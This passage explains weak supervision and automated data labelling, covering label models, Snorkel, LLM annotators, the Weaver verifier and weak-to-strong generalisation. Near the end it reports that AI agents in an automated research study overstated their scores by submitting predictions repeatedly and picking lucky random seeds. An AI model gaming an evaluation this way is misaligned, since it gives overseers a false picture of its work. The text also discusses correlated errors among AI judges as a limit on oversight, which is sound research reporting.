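Since nobody knows the true labels, the model adds up both possibilities for each example. Fitting it means finding the values of α and β that maximise

Σ over examples of ln [ P(its votes, true label yes) + P(its votes, true label no) ]

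These are the values that make the observed votes most probable. When the functions are independent, this is equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model behind Dawid and Skene's method. But crowdsourcing usually involves many workers who each label a few items, whereas here a few functions each label a large part of the dataset.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

Counting votes gives an estimate of coverage. It is harder to see how to estimate accuracy without any true labels, but an example with three functions shows how. Suppose the functions never abstain and make independent mistakes, and the two classes are equally common. If yes is +1 and no is −1, a function's vote multiplied by the true label is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. For a function with accuracy a, the average of this product is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1.

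Now multiply the votes of two functions. The true label would enter this product twice and cancel, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Because the mistakes are independent,

average of (vote 1 × vote 2) = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The left side requires only the votes. If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the factors 2a − 1 are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and a developer would observe the following:

| Functions | How often they agree | Average product of votes |
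|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 54% | 0.08 |

To find the accuracy of function 1, multiply the two averages that involve it and divide by the one that does not. The factors for functions 2 and 3 cancel, leaving

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so a₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and would make a₁ 0.1. The votes alone cannot rule this out, so the method must assume that the functions are mostly better than guessing. It also needs at least three functions, because two would give one equation with two unknowns.

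The estimates are poor when there are few examples. With 1,000, chance typically moves each average by about 0.03. If the average for functions 2 and 3 came out at 0.11 instead of 0.08, the estimated accuracy of function 1 would fall to 0.84, and at 0.05 it would be slightly above 1, which is impossible. With 100,000 examples, a typical error in that average changes the estimate by only about 0.01. The extra examples cost little because nobody has to label them.

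With the accuracies known, suppose that function 1 votes yes on an example while functions 2 and 3 vote no:

yes: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108
no: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042

The probability of yes is 0.108 / 0.150, or 0.72. A majority vote would have said no.

### Training the final model

The label model's output serves as training data for another model, which reads the text itself. Ratner and colleagues train this final model with a noise-aware loss, which is the ordinary loss averaged over the possible labels. In the example above, it is

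0.72 × (loss if the label is yes) + 0.28 × (loss if the label is no)

With the logarithmic loss, a final model that gives yes a probability of 0.72 has a loss of 0.59 on this example. One that gives yes a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.30, so the loss penalizes more confidence than the votes justify. Examples with clear votes influence the final model more than examples with doubtful ones.

Passing on how reliable each label is may matter more than settling conflicts between functions. On a task of extracting facts from news articles, 40 functions labelled 29% of the examples but contradicted one another on only 0.15%. The label model could hardly have reversed many labels, yet it still beat the old fixed-order script by 1.9 points of F1 with hand-built features and by 3.1 with a neural network. (F1, given here out of 100, is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's positive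 answers that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives it finds.) Most of that gain probably came from the reliability information.

A final model can also recognise cases that none of the functions cover. In an example from Ratner and colleagues, all 33 functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the neural network trained on the functions' labels correctly found a causal link. The final model can also use a different kind of data from the functions. In one project, the functions labelled cases from radiologists' written reports, and the final model learned to detect abnormalities in the matching X-ray images. It scored 72.0 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking gets 100, compared with 76.2 for a model trained on hand labels. Training a final model doesn't always help, however. On the marriage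 task, the final model's F1 was 54.2, slightly below the label model's 57.4.

### Functions that share mistakes

The calculation of accuracy from agreement depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose function 1 still has an accuracy of 0.9, but function 3 is now a copy of function 2, and both have an accuracy of 0.6. Function 1's average product with each of them is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1. The formula then gives

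function 1: √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, an accuracy of 0.58
function 2: √(0.16 × 1 / 0.16) = 1, an accuracy of 1.00

The method rates the weak functions as perfect and the good one as little better than a coin toss. More data will not help, because these are the correct averages for functions of this kind. Having more good functions than copies does not necessarily correct the error either. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which are independent and 99% accurate, while the other five are copies of a single coin toss. A label model that assumes independence estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good functions are 50% accurate.

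Exact copies are rare, but near copies are common because people write several versions of the same text pattern or draw on overlapping databases. The 2016 paper lets users declare these links by hand, for example that two functions are similar or that one fixes the other's errors. Non-experts found this hard, and the links changed whenever someone edited a function. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of functions whose votes are correlated and adds these correlations to the label model, starting with the strongest. When the researchers pooled 125 functions that different people had written for the marriage task, this raised the label model's F1 to 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's set.

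The fix is only partial, because accurate functions also agree when they all give the true label, and a program has to work out from the votes how much agreement this leaves unexplained. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious approach in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*. They point out that developers often keep only labels with a high estimated probability, say above 0.9, and that if just 60% of those are correct, the final model will learn many errors. Their method considers every assignment of label probabilities that fits what is known about the functions, such as how often they abstain and limits on how often they err. It then reports the lowest and highest share of correct labels that a group of examples could have. If that range is 0.5 to 0.7 for labels with estimated probabilities above 0.9, the developer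 knows not to trust them. The guarantee holds only if the limits on the functions' errors are right, so the method still needs some outside information about accuracy.

### What the theory promises

Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, error falls at the same rate with more unlabelled examples in data programming as with more labelled examples in ordinary training, ignoring logarithmic factors. In both cases, halving the gap between a model's error and the best achievable error takes roughly four times as many examples. The theorem assumes that the number of labelling functions stays fixed, and its simple version also assumes that each function labels 30% to 50% of the examples and is right 80% to 90% of the time.

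The theorem describes how error shrinks and is of little use for planning a dataset. With an error parameter of 0.1 and the 2,000 functions that the simple version requires, it asks for more than 300,000 unlabelled examples, whereas the projects in the 2016 paper had between 7 and 146 functions. A fuller version covers smaller numbers. Three conditions also have to hold:

- The votes must follow the label model's assumptions, including independence in the simple version. A further theorem covers functions with known kinds of dependence.
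- Training must bring the final model close to the lowest noise-aware loss it can reach.
- Once the votes are known, the rest of the example must carry no further information about the true label.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with the method's most attractive feature. If it held for the magnesium sentence, where every function abstained, the wording could not have helped the neural network find the answer. The theorem explains why a few rules and a lot of unlabelled text can be enough to learn what the rules express, but not why a final model can do better than the rules. The evidence for that is experimental.

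### Snorkel in use

Snorkel, the software that put these ideas into practice, grew out of weekly office hours and hackathons at Stanford. Early collaborators included the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Food and Drug Administration. Google later tried the approach in a system called Snorkel DryBell, the subject of a 2019 case study. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites that study as an example of the approach's wide use in industry.

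The best-known evidence for Snorkel's speed is a user study in the 2017 paper. Fifteen researchers, mostly from biomedical fields, attended a two-day workshop. All could program in Python, but few had used Snorkel. The first day was a course on labelling functions, including 2.5 hours for participants to write their own for the marriage task. One declined to write any. For comparison, the team divided labels from crowd workers into sets that each represented seven hours of work, at ten seconds per label. The average F1 was 30.4 for the participants' models and 20.9 for the models trained on hand labels. The claim that experts built models 2.8 times faster and 45.5% better than with seven hours of hand labelling comes from these numbers.

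The 2.8 figure is seven hours divided by 2.5, which excludes the teaching. With lessons, the day also lasted seven hours, so first-time users saved no time, although a second project would go faster. Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the hand-labelled models, so the average partly reflects a few very good results, the best of which was 48.7. The task also suited rules because only about 8% of the candidate pairs were positive. Seven hours of hand labelling would have produced some 2,500 labels but only about 200 positive examples. The study is fair evidence that rules find rare cases efficiently, but weaker evidence about tasks where examples of every class are easy to find or the pattern is hard to put into words.

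The labelling functions lost their advantage when more hand labels were available. On the marriage task, a model trained on the full crowdsourced set scored 54.2, the same as the researchers' own functions achieved. On a task about chemicals that cause diseases, hand labels scored higher, 47.3 to 45.3. Getting similar results from a few dozen functions would still save a lot of money, as long as the alternative really is weeks or months of annotation.

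### A few clean labels

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Weaker Than You Think* that published methods for learning from weak labels also used a validation set of correctly labelled examples, often thousands, to choose settings and to stop training before the model fitted the wrong labels. A developer could have trained on those examples instead.

"Weaker Than You Think" tested five methods on eight datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark of datasets with ready-made weak labels. With weak validation labels, or with settings chosen at random, the methods barely beat the weak labels themselves. With clean validation labels the methods worked, and about 30 labels per class gave most of the benefit. But training a model directly on the clean labels usually made better use of them. On three of four text classification datasets, a language model fine-tuned on ten clean examples per class beat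 COSINE, one of the strongest methods, which used the clean examples only for validation. On tasks about relations between terms, fine-tuning needed 10 to 20 examples per class to beat COSINE. On one dataset for finding names in text, it needed 400 clean sentences, still far fewer than the more than 100,000 weakly labelled sentences COSINE used. COSINE did better on the classification tasks when there were fewer than about five clean examples per class.

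Weak labels still had some value in these experiments. Simply fine-tuning a model first on weak labels and then on clean ones did about as well as the elaborate methods. The criticism applies most strongly to the years of work on those methods, and to any comparison that ignores the effort of labelling validation data.

In reply, Zhang and colleagues built BoxWRENCH, arguing that the old datasets were too easy. Most had few classes of similar size and needed no special knowledge, and some of the labelling functions were poorly written. BoxWRENCH's tasks include sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and finding unfair clauses in terms of service, for which a law student wrote the functions. For each task, the team looked for the crossover point. This is the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone catches up with the better of training on weak labels alone and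 training on weak labels followed by clean ones.

Their results confirmed the earlier finding on the old datasets, where the crossover came at under 200 labels on four of six tasks. On two of the new tasks, the bank questions and a set of product reviews in 31 categories, it came at more than 1,000 labels. Better functions also raised the crossover. On a task about chemicals and proteins, the crossover in F1 rose from about 800 labels to about 1,600 after the team rewrote some functions with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience.

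The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because one counts labels in total and the other counts them per class. Spread over 77 types of question, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, which is within the range where direct training began to outperform weak supervision in the 2023 experiments. The number of classes therefore explains much of the difference, though weak supervision still has an advantage with so many classes, since one person may find it easier to write rules for all 77 than to find a dozen examples of each.

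A crossover point also does not show how much weak labels help before it is reached. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the tasks, with small and large numbers of clean labels. In every column but the last, the model trained first on weak labels, combined by the method named, and then on the clean labels.

| Task | Clean labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Snorkel | FlyingSquid | Clean labels only |
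|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses (F1) | 50 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| | 200 | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| Chemicals and proteins (accuracy) | 100 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 50.4 |
| | 1,607 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (accuracy) | 127 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| | 2,033 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

With about a hundred clean labels, weak supervision adds 12 points on the chemistry task and 6 on the voice requests, but with all the clean labels it adds less than half a point on either. The benefit stays large only on the unfair clauses. More than 90% of the sentences in that dataset belong to one class, so a random sample of 200 contains few examples of any other class. This matches the marriage study, where positive examples were also rare.

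In the table, majority vote also does about as well as the statistical label models, and better than FlyingSquid, which estimates accuracies from groups of three functions. A label model can produce results like the 0.72 in the worked example above when its assumptions hold, but real functions overlap in their mistakes, and many examples have too few votes for weighting to matter. Ratner and colleagues predicted part of this in 2017. Weights help mainly when examples have a moderate number of votes, because with few votes there is little conflict to resolve, and with very many the majority is usually right. In five of their own projects, the label model improved label accuracy over a majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 points.

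People can reuse labelling functions, an advantage that neither set of scores captures. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice requests into English, applied the existing English functions without writing new ones, and trained models in the original languages on the resulting labels. Models trained directly on clean labels needed more than 1,000 of them in each language to match their performance.

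A hospital project shows why the question of clean labels matters outside benchmarks. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center worked with Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the Stanford project, on a model to find HER-2-positive patients for clinical trials. Clinical experts wrote eight rules for classifying records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The final model was 93% accurate, but the result lacks the comparison required by the standard of the 2023 critique, with a model trained directly on the 3,200 records.

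### Functions written by language models

Writing the labelling functions takes skill and time, and language models can now do much of it. Alchemist prompts a language model to write labelling programs from a description of the task. DataSculpt also shows the model some examples and produces far more functions, including 6,241 for one collection of medical abstracts. Once written, the programs can label a million more examples almost for free, which avoids paying for a language model call on each one.

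Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, found that these systems tend to write lists of obvious words. One Alchemist function for restaurant reviews looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "rude staff". No function from either system labelled a review complaining that a business had closed to the public without updating its website, because the review contained no such phrase.

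Their own system, EXPONA, adds two other kinds of function to the keyword rules. One is a small classifier that uses word frequencies, and the other uses a language model's numerical representation of the text. Both learn from a small hand-labelled sample, usually about 1.5% to 3% of the data, and abstain when they are unsure. The system also uses the sample to discard inaccurate functions. On a set of financial comments, its 58 functions led to a final F1 of 61.7, against 49.1 for DataSculpt's 185. On the voice requests, label quality peaked at 20 functions of each kind and fell at 40, although the larger set covered more examples.

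Lam and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the hand-labelled sample alone, the comparison that Zhu and colleagues had asked for. This network beat Alchemist on seven of the eleven datasets and DataSculpt on ten. EXPONA never did worse than the network, but its gain was about four points or less on nine datasets, including the medical abstracts, where there was none. It gained 16 points on YouTube comments, where the sample had 18 labels, and 11 points on the financial comments, where it had 87. Weak labels are therefore still worth most when clean ones are very scarce, even when the functions are generated automatically. Majority vote remained competitive here as well, although Dawid and Skene's method produced better labels for the financial comments.

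Other researchers keep a person in charge of the rules. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users write labelling rules by filling in a structured form instead of writing code. The system then selects the texts for which the rules give the most conflicting labels or the model's confidence is lowest, and a language model suggests corrections to the labels and the rules. In a comparison with Snorkel, hand labelling and labelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo, users of the system reached similar or better accuracy in much less time.

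Researchers have also used weak supervision to find errors in hand-made labels, which earlier work tried to match. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checks two benchmarks, BIRD and Spider, that pair questions in English with reference SQL database queries. Four language models from different companies each write a query for every question. Labelling functions then vote on whether the reference query is right, for instance by comparing the results of the queries or by checking that a question beginning "how many" leads to a count. A label model combines the votes, and its most confident labels are used to train models that predict which language model to trust on which kind of query.

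On 298 questions that people had checked, this method reached an F1 of 91.9 for detecting errors, compared with 89.0 for a plain majority vote of the four models. The team estimates that 37% of the references in BIRD's development set and 27% of those in Spider's are wrong. A manual check of 200 BIRD questions had found errors in 34%, so the 37% estimate is plausible. The method's main risk, as with the copied functions, is that the models share errors. The researchers calculate that if each model is right 65% of the time and the models fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong and still agree is at most 1.5%. The real figure would be higher if the models misread an ambiguous question in the same way, which they may do because they have learned from much the same web text.

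### From software to finished datasets

The method's inventors founded Snorkel AI in 2019 to sell labelling software. Fortune (2021) reported that investors had valued the company at $1 billion, and gave as an example customer a financial firm that labels documents with keywords. In September 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. By then it was selling finished datasets and simulated environments in which developers train models by reinforcement learning. According to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), the company's annualised revenue had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, mainly because of this new business.

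The company's growth shows how much AI laboratories will pay for specialised data, but it is poor evidence for the usefulness of labelling functions. The company now draws on tens of thousands of experts in fields such as programming, law and medicine, and its products include worked solutions, explanations of reasoning and rankings of answers, none of which a keyword rule could produce. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, who was lead author on both Snorkel papers, expects people to help produce all the data that laboratories use for the foreseeable future. He also says that all of it will need synthetic and automated methods to keep up with increasingly complex tasks.

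## Labels from language models

A language model can also label each item without a labelling function. This costs more per item than running a small program, but the model can handle wording that the rules don't cover. The main risk is that its mistakes are seldom random. If it mislabels one kind of item, it repeats the error across the whole dataset, far beyond the few hundred labels that a careless worker might get wrong.

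### Setting up a model annotator

The developer starts by giving the model an instruction much like the guidelines for human annotators. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had models mark the names in a text and sort them by type. Their simplest instruction defines four types (people, organisations, places and other names) and tells the model to reply only in JSON, a structured format that software can read. The reply lists each name with the model's confidence and reason.

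When each item needs a single label, the instruction lists the allowed ones, and a program finds the label in the reply. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used a program that converts the reply to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for an allowed label. If the model reasoned first, the program reads only the last line. Some developers add a round of corrections. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) describes three follow-up prompts for marking names, with which the model removes false entries, adds missing ones and then corrects the types.

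The developer then compares the model's labels with human labels on a sample. A poor match may mean that the model is bad at the task or that the task is ambiguous. To tell these apart, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, have two more people label the sample using the model's instructions. If the model is one step off on a graded scale for 20% of the items and the people are one step off for 10%, the method attributes a third of the model's errors to the task, or 10/(10 + 20). This is only a rough guide, since the method would attribute only half of the errors to the task even if the people were also off on 20%.

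Developers can also have people check doubtful labels, such as those the model gives with low confidence or those that differ between two prompts. This saves human effort, but it misses errors that the model makes confidently and consistently.

### Models against crowd workers

Xu and colleagues report that models match or beat crowd workers on many fairly objective tasks, such as marking names or finding relations between terms, and are less consistent on subjective ones. NoiseBench, a set of texts with several competing sets of name labels, allows a direct comparison. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored the sets against corrected labels:

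| Source of the labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 94.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, detailed instruction | 85.0 |
| Crowd workers, better set | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain instruction | 75.1 |
| Distant supervision | 67.8 |
| Crowd workers, ordinary set | 63.3 |
| Weak supervision | 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.4 |

The best model labels were better than those from both crowds but much worse than the experts' labels. Changing only the instruction made a difference of ten points, and a developer without correct labels would not have known which instruction to use.

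Results are much worse for hate speech in Bangla, which people also often disagree about. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, all released by early 2025. Some labels changed when only the identity in the instruction was changed, for example from a male annotator to a female one. Larger models were not reliably better. On comments about politicians, GPT-4o Mini had an F1 of 42.4.

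### When the labels decide a scientific result

Social scientists use model labels as measurements, for example to test whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) checked how often such tests lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies, had 18 models label the texts under various prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

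Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and those from the smallest models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models, and it approached 70% when the human-labelled result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. Some of this risk would exist with any change of annotator, because changing a few labels can reverse a borderline result. The study would be easier to interpret if a second group of people had relabelled the texts, to show how often human annotators disagree.

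By choosing among the tested models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Yet the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Both findings can hold because no wording is reliably better than the others, but each shifts the results a little, so a dishonest researcher can try several and report the one that gives the desired result.

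Kotte had three small models from 2023 and 2024 label tweets under four prompts and examined the direction of their errors. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Mistral flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets as hate speech. All three models underestimated the share of tweets opposed to abortion, which was 67.5%. Their estimates ranged from 28% to 44% with the neutral prompt and did not exceed 54% with any prompt.

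Kotte attributes these errors to social-desirability bias, a preference for the more acceptable answer. This explanation is hard to test because it would account for both flagging too little and flagging too much. Whatever their cause, the errors can mislead researchers. Zephyr put the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%, which was exactly right only because it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. A researcher who checked only the total would have trusted Zephyr's labels, and could then have gone wrong when comparing two groups of users.

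### Correcting the total with a human sample

A small random sample of human labels can remove this kind of bias. Suppose a model labels 44% of 100,000 tweets as opposing a policy. The researcher draws 400 of the tweets at random for people to label. People label 67% of this sample as opposed, and the model labels 43%. The model's figure is about 24 points too low, so the researcher adds 24 points to the original 44% and reports 68%. The correction works whatever the cause of the bias, if the human labels are right and the sample is random. A sample of only the doubtful tweets would give the wrong correction, because the model's error rate on those differs from its overall error rate.

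Accurate models also make the estimate more precise. If half the tweets are really opposed, 400 human labels alone give an estimate with a typical error of 2.5 points. Adding a model that is right on 90% of the tweets, with errors that balance out, reduces this to 1.6 points, which would otherwise take 1,000 human labels. If the model is right on only 70%, the simple correction has a typical error of 2.7 points, which is worse than using the 400 human labels alone.

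Baumann and colleagues tested two methods that extend this idea to statistical tests. Design-based supervised learning corrects the estimated effect using a random sample of items labelled by people. Confidence-driven inference has people label more of the items on which the model is unsure, and corrects for this by giving extra weight to items that were less likely to be selected. Both methods reduced false positives to the intended rate, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

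Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave about 10% false positives, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. A sample that small seldom shows any effect, real or not, so its low false positive rate is not very impressive. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong. A correction removes bias, but precise estimates still require accurate model labels or more human labels.

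### Weaver: many weak judges

Correcting a total leaves the individual labels as they were, and a model in training learns from individual labels. One way to improve those is to combine several models. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, did this for the label "correct" or "incorrect" on an answer to a question. Their system, Weaver, treats 33 models as weak voters. Some are reward models, which developers train to score replies, and the rest are language models with an instruction to judge the answer. It works as follows:

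1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes 100 answers to each question.
2. Every voter scores every answer. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and drops voters of low quality.
3. Weaver estimates how often each voter approves right and wrong answers from how often pairs of voters agree, as a label model does with labelling functions. Correct labels for 1% of the questions, some five to ten of them, supply the overall share of right answers.
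4. Bayes' rule turns the votes on each answer into a probability that it is correct, and Weaver picks the most probable one.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| How the answer was chosen | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
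| Most common of 100 answers | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Weaver gains 15.5 points over majority voting, which here means choosing the most common answer. Not all of this gain comes from the weights. In separate comparisons, Weaver beat a plain average of the voters' scores by 2.4 to 10.1 points. That is still more than label models usually gain over a majority vote of labelling functions, probably because Weaver's voters are so uneven, with success rates up to 37.5 points apart. Weaver uses its voters unchanged, whereas people can rewrite a poor labelling function.

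Weaver does poorly on very hard competition mathematics, where few of the 100 answers are right. It also needs a lot of computing, because dozens of large models must read every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore used Weaver's probabilities as labels to train a model with only 400 million parameters, which kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by 99.97%.

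A deeper problem is that the voting models share mistakes, as copied labelling functions did. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models make the same mistakes than their accuracy would produce by chance. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. Each added judge therefore provides less new information than it would if its mistakes were independent.

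### Students that copy their annotator

Developers often use a large model's labels to train a small one that is cheaper to run. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the small model performs about as well as the large one. On OntoNotes, a dataset with 18 types of name, the large model had an F1 of 66.2 and the small one 65.5. The same small model reached 82.0 when trained on correct labels. On three other datasets, using correct labels instead raised the small model's F1 by 9 to 14 points.

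Most of the student's errors were in the same places as the annotator's. The overlap was 79% for names the student missed and 81% for names it marked with the wrong boundaries, compared with 63% for names it invented and 55% for names it gave the wrong type. Some overlap is inevitable because some names are hard for any model. But omissions are also easy to learn, because a missed name is treated as ordinary text in training, so the student learns to skip similar names.

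The team tried excluding suspect labels from the loss, using separate rules for missed names and other errors. The best rule for each dataset raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, roughly a tenth of the gain from correct labels. On NoiseBench, excluding all the wrong labels and no others recovered nearly all of that gain, but this requires knowing which labels are wrong.

### Weak teachers and strong students

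In weak-to-strong generalisation, the student is the more capable model and ends up better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

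share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the share is 0.5. A student that merely copies its teacher gets 0.

With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks, but only about 10% on predicting which chat replies people prefer, the task closest to real supervision. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In follow-up experiments, EleutherAI's *weak to strong* found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one method, a version of this confidence term.

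Later work has clarified when the student corrects its teacher, and one condition is that training stops early enough. Burns and colleagues had already seen students improve and then get worse within a single pass through the data, as they began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of simple image networks. When data is plentiful, the student corrects labels early, but further training can undo the gain. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that larger students beat smaller teachers only when the students had a limited amount of teacher-labelled text to learn from. With enough of it, they ended up matching the teacher, so more labels from a weak teacher can make a strong student worse.

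The student must also know something that the teacher does not. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simplified model how a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and supply the hard parts from its own pretraining. Goel and colleagues found matching evidence in 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. Students gained most where their mistakes differed from the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). The team also compared each student with a copy of it trained on correct labels. Where the teacher was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 72% of the time. Where the teacher was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, which the team credits to knowledge passed on by the teacher. The 42% figure is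 weak evidence for this, because the tasks have two possible answers and guessing would be right half the time.

The best recent methods use the student's knowledge to decide which labels to trust. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. AI agents working on the same problem for five days reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, finds a pattern inside the student that separates right answers from wrong ones, and gives much less weight to examples where this pattern disagrees with the teacher's label. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to err on each example, recomputes the labels, retrains the student and repeats. Dawid and Skene's method similarly alternates between estimating annotators' error rates and estimating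 the true labels.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods work, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and sometimes picked out lucky random seeds. The team also tested two of the methods on new subjects, mathematics and code. One worked on both, but the other failed on code, where the student's own predictions were poor. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, the method that had scored 0.78 gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The team thinks the gain was small because the base model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

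## How a dataset is judged: training experiments and documentation

To find out which of two corpora of web text is better, researchers train the same model on each, with the same settings and the same amount of computing, and give both models the same tests. They need this comparison because they can't check a corpus against a correct answer, as they can with a label.

Even this simple design requires a decision about what "the same" means. Equal dataset size is a poor basis for comparing filters, because a stricter filter leaves less data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) instead fixes the pool that everyone selects from and the number of examples the model sees in training. If that number is 12.8 billion, the model goes through a dataset of 6.4 billion examples twice and one of 3.2 billion four times. For language models, researchers usually estimate training compute, in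 arithmetic operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

### Shared benchmarks

Andrew Ng's contest with handwritten Roman numerals was an early public version of the experiment. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants raised the model's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% by changing only the images and labels, compared with 90.2% for people. Choosing examples well and adding altered copies worked better than correcting labels, which the organisers had expected to win. DataPerf turned the format into five standing benchmarks. In one, entrants pick at most 25 or 60 sound clips from a noisy collection to train a detector of spoken words in English, Portuguese or Indonesian. Others involve choosing images, finding faulty data and deciding which data to buy.

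DataComp did the same on a much larger scale for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. Entrants filter a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs or, in a separate track, bring their own data. The organisers' code then trains a model on the result and runs 38 tests on it. Training takes about four hours on one graphics processor at the smallest of the four sizes, and about 40,000 hours at the largest. The organisers' best dataset kept 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it classified 79.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's original CLIP, which had the same architecture and computing budget.

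*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to language models. Its benchmark, DCLM, has a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, 53 tests and five training scales, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens. The main score, CORE, averages 22 of the tests after rescaling each so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. On a test with four options, 40% accuracy becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20 out of 100. A model of about 7 billion parameters had a CORE score of 34.2 when trained on C4, a widely used older corpus, and 41.0 when trained with the same recipe on data selected by the team's best filter.

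### Loss, test scores and chance

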